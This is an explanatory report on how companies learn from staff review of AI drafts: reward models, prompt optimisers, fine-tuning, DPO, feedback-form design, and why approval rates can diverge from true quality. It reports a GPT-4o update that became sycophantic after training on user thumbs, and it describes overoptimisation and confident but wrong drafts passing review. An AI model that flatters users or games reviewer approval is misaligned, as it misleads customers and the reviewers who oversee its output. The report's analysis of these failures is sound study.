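# Learning from human review in deployed enterprise AI: reward models, prompt optimisation and the gap between approval and quality

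## What review workflows produce and what is learned from it

Many companies use language models to draft work that a person then checks. Support staff check replies before customers get them, and developers check code as it appears in their editor. Each check can leave a record of the request, the model's output and what the person did with it. Companies use these records to improve the system that wrote the drafts, an arrangement engineers often call a data flywheel. The method descends from research in which AI developers paid people to compare outputs side by side. The judgements now also come from people who are busy with other work, such as answering a customer or writing software.

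### A support desk

At a support desk, for example, a model might draft 10,000 replies a week for staff to approve, edit or reject. A customer writes that the company has charged her twice, and the model drafts an apology that promises a refund within five days. The reviewer knows that refunds to her bank take ten, corrects the number and sends the reply. The desk's software stores the customer's message, the draft and the correction together as a review record. Many records will contain less feedback, often only a click on "approve". But they take little extra work to collect, since staff had to check the replies anyway, and the desk collects about half a million of them in a year.

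*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb pilot in which 40 support agents handled more than 5,000 customer cases with a model's help. For each case, the agents saw two drafts in random order and marked which they preferred and by how much. They also recorded whether they had adopted a draft and why, whether the help documents behind it were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. Each agent did this for about eleven cases a day on top of ordinary work. Airbnb's earlier process used spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and updating the models took three months. The pilot cut that to weeks, and agents' adoption rate rose by 4.5% after retraining.

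### Three things the records can change

A model and its written instructions make up the policy, the system that turns a customer's message into a draft. The desk can use its records to build a scorer for drafts, rewrite the instructions, or change the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine how it responds).

A reward model is one kind of scorer, trained on human judgements to score outputs as people would. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace the part that produces words with a part that produces a single number. A reward model trained on the desk's past approvals and rejections could score a new draft before anyone read it. The desk could then send the highest-scoring of several drafts to the reviewer, compare two versions of the system before release, or use the score as the target for further training.

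An LLM judge scores outputs without any such training. It is a general-purpose language model that grades each output against written criteria, such as "does the reply state the correct refund period?" The desk's records can still show whether the judge's grades agree with those of staff. Companies often use judges and human feedback together. At Airbnb, a judge screened the agents' annotations and removed 34.5% of the examples before the team retrained the drafting model. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), an account of NVIDIA's NVInfo assistant, uses both users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with their reasons, and a judge's correctness score, which was 4.2 out of 5 before the feedback project began.

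The prompt is the set of instructions that the model receives with every request, such as the tone to take, the refund rules and what never to promise. Someone can read a week of rejection comments and amend the prompt by hand. A prompt optimiser is a program that rewrites the prompt repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* used Good or Bad marks, written critiques and the results of automatic graders. It returned one new prompt per run, and customers had to start any further runs themselves. OpenAI warned that a rewritten prompt could do worse than the original on particular inputs. It scheduled this version of the tool, which worked from a customer's own examples, for shutdown on 30 November 2026.

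Supervised fine-tuning is one of several ways to train the model itself by changing its weights. The developer supplies inputs paired with good outputs and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write those outputs. The desk's corrected replies are well suited to this, but a rejection without a correction gives the model nothing to imitate.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a draft, the draft receives a score (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring drafts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from a reward model or directly from people's behaviour. The code editor Cursor uses developers' behaviour to train Tab, a feature that suggests their next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the developer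 accepts, minus 0.25 for one the developer rejects, and zero for showing nothing. With these values, a suggestion has a positive average reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when the chance is lower. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate, which together imply that developers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

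Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Each pair contains two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better, such as the desk's corrected refund reply and the original draft. DPO adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measured against the model before training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this comparison also limits how far the new model drifts from the starting model, which reinforcement learning methods usually do with a separate penalty. In the experiments in the original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), DPO matched or beat the established methods with very little tuning.

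Not every company can use all of these. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that OpenAI told developers that prompting had become cheaper and faster and that it saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Companies can still fine-tune Google's and Anthropic's models through cloud platforms, and anyone with the skill and hardware can train an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) names Thomson Reuters, Cursor and Reddit among the companies exploring this. Thomson Reuters first tried light fine-tuning and found that the model improved on the target tasks but got worse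 at others. It now trains an open-weight model in several stages. For an ordinary support desk, the instructions and the scorer are probably easier to change than the model.

Some of what reviewers report lies outside all three. Training on approvals can't supply a missing policy document, so Airbnb asked agents to flag missing knowledge and retrained its document search as well as its drafting model.

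### From paid comparisons to feedback at work

Learning a reward from human choices predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots, then trained the agents on a reward inferred from the choices. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some new behaviours. Comparison also suits language, because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods.

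Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They released 64,832 comparisons in which paid annotators had picked the better of two summaries. They trained a reward model on such choices, then used reinforcement learning to train a summarisation model to score higher on it. People preferred this model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human summaries.

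That project put much of its effort into working with the annotators. In earlier work, annotators had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre, and the models had learned from those ratings. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the project, describes how the researchers tried to fix this. They used about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, and communicated with them through a shared chat room and video calls. Annotators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. However, the annotators still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum permitted length.

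Two years later the same method produced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked four to nine outputs at a time for the reward model. They preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Most of the requests came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, but contractors made the judgements. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that annotators might do better to edit outputs or write critiques than to compare them, and staff who check drafts at work routinely do both.

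Since then, more of the judgements have come from people using the product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's reply. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, by March 2026 Cursor was turning developers' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Lambert writes that professional workforces still generate the preference data for the most popular models.

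### Annotators, reviewers and users

The evidence on learning from feedback therefore comes from three groups of people, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

Paid annotators have written guidelines and, if the project is well run, time, but they don't know the situation behind each request. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had not written the requests and could not see the context in which anyone would use the answers, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. The contractors' preferences also depended on their instructions and on being paid, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

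Workplace reviewers can see the situation behind a draft. A support agent has the customer's history open, knows the policy and will have to deal with the complaint if the reply is wrong. This context seems to improve their judgements. When Airbnb checked annotations against what agents had sent to customers, agreement on preferences was 0.83 for judgements made during live work and 0.64 for those from the older offline process. The tools also changed, so context may not explain all of the gain. But a reviewer's main aim is to finish the case. Approval means that the reviewer judged a draft good enough to send at that moment, and reviewers can get this wrong for reasons such as a long queue or too much trust in the machine.

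End users know best what they wanted, but they often can't tell whether they got it, since many asked because they did not know the answer. They also have no duty to respond. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, found that 76% of early customers' interactions with an Adobe assistant drew no explicit feedback, and that about 30% of the feedback came from one person. At Meta, roughly one message in a thousand received a heart reaction, which people often used to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues still argue that users are a better guide than annotators, because annotators' priorities may differ from users'.

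Developers who use coding tools fall somewhere between reviewers and users. They asked for the code, but checking it is also part of their job, and they often soon find out whether it runs.

### What the optimiser has to go on

The desk wants true quality, meaning how well a reply serves its purpose when judged with enough time, information and hindsight, but it has only a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the approval rate. Suppose the reviewer in the refund case had been in a hurry and approved the promise of five days. The stored record would look exactly like that of a correct reply. Supervised fine-tuning would then train the model to imitate the mistake, and a reward model would learn to score similar promises highly.

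Approval carries information, or none of the methods above would work, but it misses errors that the reviewer cannot see. An early version of Adobe's assistant had error rates above 50%, yet surveys and feedback sessions gave no sign that users perceived a rate that high. Maharaj and colleagues responded by ranking errors by severity, with "Answer looks right, but is wrong" as the most severe category. These errors are the most likely to pass a quick review, and rewarding a system for passing review does not train it to avoid them. Training too hard on approval as a proxy for quality can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

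Cursor's engineers are more hopeful. They argue that real users trying to get things done are hard to fool, and that "if our reward truly captures what users want" then raising it must give a better model. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on that condition. The condition is most plausible for code, which tends to fail in front of the person who accepted it. It is less plausible for customer support, where an agent may never hear what happened to a customer who was given a wrong date.

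OpenAI ran into this problem with ordinary users in April 2025, after it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the rewards for a GPT-4o update. A small trial measured whether users liked the answers, and by that measure the update seemed to be an improvement, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that the thumbs data, together with other changes in the update, had probably amplified the fault.

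## Deciding what to record from reviewers

A thumbs-up in ChatGPT showed OpenAI that someone liked an answer, but not whether they liked it for being right or for being flattering. A click on "approve" at the support desk is just as hard to interpret. The desk can ask reviewers for more than a click, but every extra question takes time away from customers. It also has to decide what to ask in advance, because it can't later recover reasons that reviewers never gave.

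### Seven signals

| Signal | Cost to the reviewer | How often it arrives | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | One click | On every draft sent unchanged | The reviewer was willing to send the draft | Whether the reviewer checked it, and whether it was right |
| Rejection with a reason | Two or three clicks | On every rejected draft, if the form asks | What kind of fault the reviewer saw | What a good reply would have been |
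| Edit | Nothing beyond the normal work | Whenever a draft needs fixing | The exact words that changed | Whether the change fixed an error or suited the reviewer's taste |
| Choice between two drafts | Reading a second draft | Only when the desk shows two | Which draft is better | Whether either is good enough to send |
| Free comment | Writing a sentence or two | Rarely, unless the form asks | Faults that no list of reasons foresaw | How common the fault is |
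| Flag for missing information | Finding and naming the source | When the help documents have a gap | What the model could not have known | Whether the model would have used it correctly |
| Later behaviour | Nothing | Days later, and only for some cases | What happened after the reply | Whether the reply caused it |

### Approvals and rejections

People rarely rate answers unless they have to. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for developers, and found ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns. The ratings people do give may also be unrepresentative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the chatbot Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate notably good or bad answers. The support desk avoids both problems if a reviewer must make a decision on every reply before it is sent.

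When clicking is optional, a missing click means very little. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, a support system at the cloud provider Volcano Engine, whose users often overlooked the Accept button while troubleshooting under pressure. Early versions relied on those clicks alone, which would have led the system to discard useful knowledge. Vigil now treats a click as proof that an answer helped, and reviews the conversation when there is no click. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that people react to some responses more readily than others, so the answers that get a reaction are a skewed sample.

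A rejection is clearer than silence, but it often doesn't mean the draft was wrong. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) studies a system at T-Tech that suggests a support operator's next step, which may be a click on a control in the company's software or a message to the customer. Operators accepted 87% of the suggested clicks but only 51% of the suggested messages. To find out why they rejected the rest, the researchers sorted 9,370 rejections into seven groups, had people examine 100 from each, and scaled the results up to all 9,370.

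By this estimate, 43.2% of the rejected suggestions were model errors and 37.2% were acceptable. In the acceptable cases, operators had softened the wording, made an optional check first or followed a different but permitted procedure. Another 6.9% were rejected because of something the system could not see or do, such as read an image the customer had sent. A company that treated every rejection as an error would mislabel more than a third of them. Borovkov and colleagues recommend standard reasons or graded labels, such as "acceptable with minor edits", "missing verification" and "incorrect".

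### Edits, comments and choices

An edit shows where the fault was, as when the reviewer changed the promised refund from five days to ten. But some edits don't correct a fault, such as when T-Tech's operators added emojis to messages. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a separate Airbnb system that writes case notes during a conversation. The system stores each note before and after the agent's edit. Since some edits reflect personal preference or the needs of one case, a language model and human reviewers compare the two versions, and only clear improvements go into training.

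The size of an edit is a poor guide to the seriousness of the fault. Edit distance, the usual measure, tracks how much of the text changed. Replacing "five" with "ten" can correct a false promise but barely changes the score, while rewriting a greeting can score highly without correcting anything. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) tests its measure against the time experts took to edit 800 answers to accounting questions. That is a sensible test of effort, but it doesn't show how much harm the edits prevented.

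Comments can explain what an edit leaves unclear, and they often contain something a model would not have noticed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models repair flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On naturalistic data, a large model fixed 89% of the problems with the feedback and 70% without it. A small model fixed 53% with it and 26% without it.

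In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an AI agent that handled simulated bank customers and wrote lessons from each case into a searchable memory. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory. When it also received the right solution after each failure, this rose to 2.6 times. The test conditions were favourable, since the feedback was always accurate and the agent met each task four times. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. Still, the gap between the two results suggests that the desk should record the corrected reply as well as the rejection.

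Choosing between two drafts takes time mainly because someone has to read both. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators as they judged pairs of long answers. A simple choice took 419 seconds. Also marking the passages they liked or disliked and ticking reasons brought the total to 455 seconds, only 9% longer. Agreement on the choices was moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But more detail is not always worth collecting. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), a study of image generation, found at least one setting where finer feedback gave no immediate benefit, and it advises teams with a fixed budget to consider which details are useful.

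### Later behaviour

The customer's next action is the only signal here that could reveal a mistake the reviewer missed. She may write again, for example, if the refund has not arrived after five days. Similarly, coding tools can check whether accepted code remains in the codebase, and chat apps can count emoji reactions.

However, silence could mean that she is satisfied or that she has given up. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled users' follow-up messages in 109 chatbot conversations and found that complaints and rephrased requests were common while praise was rare. Some of the praise in their wider data came from users whose chatbot had agreed to a harmful request. An automatic detector built on GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Using the content of complaints to improve the model helped on short questions but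 not on longer, more complex ones. Later behaviour is probably more useful for picking out cases for a second look than for labelling replies as good or bad.

### Airbnb's pilot in full

The Airbnb pilot collected most of these signals together. Its agents served US customers through a messaging channel where replies were due within hours, so they had time to annotate during a case. They compared two drafts and marked the preferred one as slightly better, better or significantly better. They then explained whether they adopted a draft, scored the documents behind it and named any missing knowledge.

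Human experts and an LLM then checked whether the annotations contradicted the reply the agent had sent. For example, an agent might prefer one draft and send the other, or mark a policy as irrelevant and then base the reply on it. Zhao and colleagues call the share of annotations without such contradictions "agreement". They compared the pilot with Airbnb's earlier offline process, in which people annotated logs and simulated cases, and with the models in use before the pilot.

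| Measure | Before the pilot | Offline annotations | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on preference | – | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on adoption | – | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Agreement on document relevance | – | 0.436 | 0.923 |
| Recall (relevant documents found in the top 75) | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision (relevant documents among the top 8) | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
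| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

People preferred the retrained system's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old system's in 33%.

The pilot's most reliable result is probably the cut in updating time from months to weeks. The offline annotations alone produced between 40% and 70% of the total gain on the quality measures, which means much of the improvement came from retraining on annotations, whether live or offline. The test cases also came from the live annotations, which favours models trained on similar data. Agreement measures consistency rather than correctness, so an agent who prefers a draft with the wrong refund date and then sends it still counts as agreeing.

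The LLM filter used on the drafting model's training examples also removed 14.3% of those for document search. Without the filter, recall fell from 0.708 to 0.670 and citation correctness from 0.131 to 0.112. Models trained on offline annotations got the same scores, so live feedback beat offline annotations on these two measures only when it was filtered.

Airbnb also tested whether agents had to annotate during the case. In about 2,000 further cases, some agents annotated immediately and others after the interaction. Timing made a clear difference only for missing knowledge, where agreement was 76.5% for immediate annotation and 63.9% for delayed. This may be because agents soon forget what they looked up, while the drafts are still there to compare. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend asking about missing knowledge immediately, if the customer can wait, and leaving the other three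 steps until after the reply. Agreement on preferences was only about 67% in both groups, much closer to the old offline figure than to the pilot's 0.832. This difference from the pilot, which they don't explain, makes the pilot's improvement on that step less convincing.

The median times for the four steps add up to nearly six minutes a case. The averages add up to almost sixteen, because some annotations took far longer. At eleven cases a day, annotation takes between one and three hours. The agents reportedly stayed as productive as colleagues who did no annotation, but the pilot was short, and Zhao and colleagues warn that fatigue could set in over a longer period.

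### Why preference needed adoption beside it

The most useful result for choosing signals comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. The researchers trained the drafting model on pairs where the agent called one draft "better" or "significantly better", leaving out slight preferences. They then repeated the training using only pairs that also passed a filter for adoption. This experiment started from a different model than the one in the table above.

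| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Strong preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Strong preferences, adopted replies only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on strong preferences made the replies more helpful by this measure, but their citations got worse. A preference only compares two drafts, so the preferred one may be much better written and still rely on the wrong policy. An agent deciding whether to adopt a draft judges it on its own, just before replying to a customer. Requiring both a strong preference and adoption probably removed pairs in which the better draft was still not good enough to use.

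Filtering also lost two thirds of the gain in helpfulness. Part of that loss may come from having less data, since a filter can only remove examples. The original gain may also have been partly an artefact. The helpfulness score came partly from a model trained on human preferences, and training on preferences should raise such a score whether or not the replies serve customers better. The changes in citation correctness are small and are reported without a margin of error, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

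Even so, the desk should store the preference and the adoption decision as separate fields. Averaging them into a single "quality" score would hide cases where they differ, such as a draft that won the comparison but that nobody would send. The desk also needs at least one measure, like citation correctness, that does not depend on what reviewers liked.

### Designing the form

The wording and layout of a form affect what people report. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no way to give feedback. They then asked 24 eBay staff to assess the feedback tools in some of these products, and tested their own prototype with 13 eBay users.

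The users understood thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons easily, but some took them for a simple vote and looked elsewhere when they had a serious problem to report. They also disagreed about whether a thumb referred to the text on the screen or to the whole feature. Staff found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and several users thought "Not what I was looking for" was too vague. Most users either didn't realise they could pick several reasons or weren't sure.

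Frik and colleagues recommend asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down first, then offering six to eight preset reasons, ending with "Other", and then a comment box. Everything after the vote should be optional, since people who feel obliged to explain their vote may leave without voting. They also suggest adding a separate "Report a problem" route for serious cases and keeping the options for harmful or biased output even if people seldom choose them.

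This evidence is about whether people can use a form, not whether their answers improve a model. The sample was small, and eBay funded the work and employs two of the four authors. Shoppers also differ from support staff, who review drafts as part of their job. The desk could reasonably require one reason for each rejection, but it should include an option such as "acceptable, but I preferred my own wording". Otherwise, reviewers who reject a draft as a matter of taste will have to choose a fault it did not have.

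### A record for the support desk

The layout below combines these findings, with the refund case as an example. Software can fill in most of the fields without asking the reviewer anything.

| Field | In the refund case | Reason to store it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and draft number | Case 4127, draft 1 | Connects the review to later events |
| Everything the model received | The customer's message, earlier messages and the refund policy | Separates a model's mistake from missing information |
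| Model and prompt version | Model B, prompt 14 | Shows which change in the system preceded a change in quality |
| Why the case was reviewed | Routine check of all replies | Keeps random samples apart from complaints and other selected cases, which would bias an average |
| Reviewer | Staff code 22, refunds team | Reveals personal habits and whether a few people supply most of the feedback |
| Time spent | 48 seconds | Helps to find approvals too quick for the reviewer to have read the draft |
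| Drafts shown, and their order | One draft | Makes any choice between drafts interpretable |
| Decision | Sent after an edit | Keeps approval, edit, rejection and "no response" separate |
| Reason | Wrong fact | Separates errors from matters of taste |
| Original draft and reply sent | "Five days" became "ten days" | Preserves the correction itself |
| Comment | "Her bank takes ten days" | Explains the correction |
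| Missing information | Refund times for each bank | Shows what to add to the help documents |
| Later events | No further message after 14 days | May expose a mistake that the reviewer missed |

The second field is easy to neglect. Borovkov and colleagues estimate that up to 26% of T-Tech's rejections may have come from faults in how the system assembled or shortened the context, such as leaving out a crucial message. If the desk stored only the full conversation, anyone reading it later would see information the model never received and blame the model for ignoring it.

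The time a reviewer spends on each draft needs more careful interpretation. When people choose between two options, a fast choice tends to mean a strong preference, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) found that adding response times made learning from choices more efficient. At a support desk, a fast approval could equally mean that the draft was obviously fine or that the reviewer was rushing through a long queue. If managers also used the times to appraise staff, reviewers might change how they work to suit the measure.

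Reviewers do not have time to answer every question about every reply. At Airbnb's speeds, all four annotation steps on 10,000 replies would take about 1,000 to 2,600 hours a week. A better plan is to record the decision, the final text and the automatic fields for every reply, and ask for a reason only when the reviewer edits or rejects a draft. Reviewers could then complete all four steps, with two drafts and a check of the documents, for a random 2% of cases in about 20 to 50 hours a week. They should also be able to flag missing information on any case as soon as they notice it.

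The records will contain customers' personal details, which the desk should mask before anyone uses the data for training. T-Tech replaces names and phone numbers with placeholders and gives each person in a conversation a different letter, which keeps the exchange readable. It removes attachments and contract documents altogether.

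## Checking how well approval tracks quality

The desk can't work out from its review records alone, even if they are complete, how often its staff approve replies that they should have stopped. It needs to know what share of sound drafts reviewers approve and what share of flawed drafts they approve. The overall approval rate depends on both of these and on the share of drafts that are sound.

### Two ways to reach 90%

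Suppose 80% of the desk's 10,000 weekly drafts are sound, and reviewers approve 95% of the sound drafts and 40% of the flawed ones. They approve 7,600 sound drafts and 800 flawed ones, so the approval rate is 84%, and 9.5% of the approved drafts are flawed.

The desk then installs a new version that produces sound drafts just as often but makes more convincing mistakes, so reviewers approve 70% of the flawed drafts. The approval rate rises to 90%. The same rise would have occurred if reviewers had stayed as strict as before and the share of sound drafts had grown to about 91%.

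| | Old version | Flawed drafts more convincing | More drafts sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts | 8,000 | 8,000 | 9,091 |
| Flawed drafts approved | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| Flawed replies sent | 800 | 1,400 | 364 |
| Share of approved replies that are flawed | 9.5% | 15.6% | 4.0% |

You can't tell the last two columns apart by approval rate, although one version sends customers almost four times as many flawed replies as the other. Rejections also become less reliable, with sound drafts making up 40% of those rejected from the more convincing version, up from a quarter with the old one. This is because reviewers reject as many sound drafts as before but fewer flawed ones.

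Few studies measure how often people accept both sound and flawed outputs, because someone has to know in advance which outputs are flawed. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) planted the flaws themselves. Students on a data science course wrote short research proposals, and GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for revision. Four were sound, and four contained a planted fault, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references or a data source unrelated to the proposal. Students who only chose which suggestions to take accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a reason for each decision accepted 86% and 41%, respectively.

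The comparison covers 129 students, who had less expertise and less at stake than support staff. But it shows how much the second rate can change when only the review procedure differs.

### Why flawed drafts pass

Some errors are hard to see. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. The wrong refund date is closer to this last group, since "five days" looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that this customer's bank takes ten. Omissions are difficult for a similar reason. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, points out that the reader has to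 notice that something is missing.

Reviewers also let through faults they do see. *OmniScribble* (2026), a small study of a tool for animating sketches, found that people often accepted an imperfect proposal because a better one wasn't worth the wait. Some expected a later stage of the software to smooth out the flaws. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an AI accepted sentences they only loosely agreed with, because accepting was easiest and they could edit the text later.

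Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra effort by requiring half of their workers to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, though the effect was modest. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also changed fewer figures that were already right.

This seems to conflict with the students' results, where extra work improved the decisions. That is probably because the students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so accepting no longer saved them effort. In Beck's experiment, only a rejection created more work. The support desk's form has the same weakness if it asks for a reason only after an edit or a rejection. The desk could also ask for a short reason on a small random share of approvals.

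Speed targets further discourage checking. Suppose looking up a refund date takes two minutes and always reveals a mistake if there is one. When one draft in five is flawed, staff find a flaw for every ten minutes of checking. When one in twenty is flawed, finding one takes forty minutes. A reviewer with an hourly quota of replies therefore has reason to check less as the drafts improve, and a larger share of the remaining flawed drafts will pass. Paying for accuracy may not be enough to offset this. Beck and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no clear difference, although the bonus was only £0.75.

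Time pressure can also make people rely more on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The experts were more accurate on average with the AI. But in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side, while only 29 judgements moved from the wrong side to the right one. A ten-second limit did not make these harmful reversals more common, but it did seem to make them worse. Their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it, though each figure rests on just 19 cases.

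In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate. That can be reasonable, because a second opinion often deserves about half the weight. But the experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this would help them. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull towards a number or text that someone has already seen. It could be stronger at the support desk, where reviewers see the draft before they have formed their own answer.

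Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but many still do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI system was fictitious, and few real products would be wrong so often, so these results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a hospital.

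Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer because its sources seem to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with plausible-looking sources may have been harder anyway. Trusting the sources was still reasonable, because the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. A reviewer could similarly approve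 the wrong refund date if the draft linked to a genuine refund policy.

### When reviewers' mistakes change the ranking

Reviewers don't have to be perfect for approval to be useful. Let q be the chance that a draft is sound. With the rates from the start of the example, the chance of approval is

approval = 0.95q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.40 + 0.55q.

Approval rises whenever q rises. If these rates apply to every draft, whatever its style, a draft that is more likely to be sound is also more likely to be approved. The desk can rank two versions of the system correctly even though its reviewers approve 40% of flawed drafts.

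This kind of error weakens the signal, though more data can make up for it. A ten-point improvement in quality raises approval by only 5.5 points, so the desk needs nearly three times as many reviews to detect it as it would with perfect reviewers. The effect would be even smaller at the rates in Tao's experiment, where the same improvement would raise acceptance by 1.6 points among students who simply chose and by 4.5 points among those who gave reasons.

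Collecting more reviews does not correct errors that depend on a draft's style. Suppose reviewers pass 95% of sound drafts in either style, but pass 40% of flawed drafts written plainly and 70% of flawed drafts written with confidence. If q is the share of drafts that are sound, approval for the confident drafts is 0.70 + 0.25q. A plain system that is sound 80% of the time gets 84% approval, while a confident one that is sound 75% of the time gets almost 89%. The confident system would still get higher approval if it were sound only 57% of the time. More reviews would make the desk more certain of this ranking, even though it is wrong.

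Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a reversal of this kind in an early study of chatbots. They told language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. The crowdworkers found factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers and 2.2% of the authoritative ones. When the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves, they found errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers and 24.6% of the authoritative ones. The crowdworkers missed errors in both styles, but they missed so many more in the authoritative answers that the less accurate style looked more accurate.

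The careful check covered about 300 answers across five styles, and the checkers knew what they were testing, so the exact error rates are uncertain. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Not every feature of style affected the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors. Complex language made little difference, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones.

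A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality and tended to give more assertive answers higher scores (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers might also sound more assured, so the correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness misled the raters. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusing to answer did. A single score can therefore hide the errors that matter most to the support desk.

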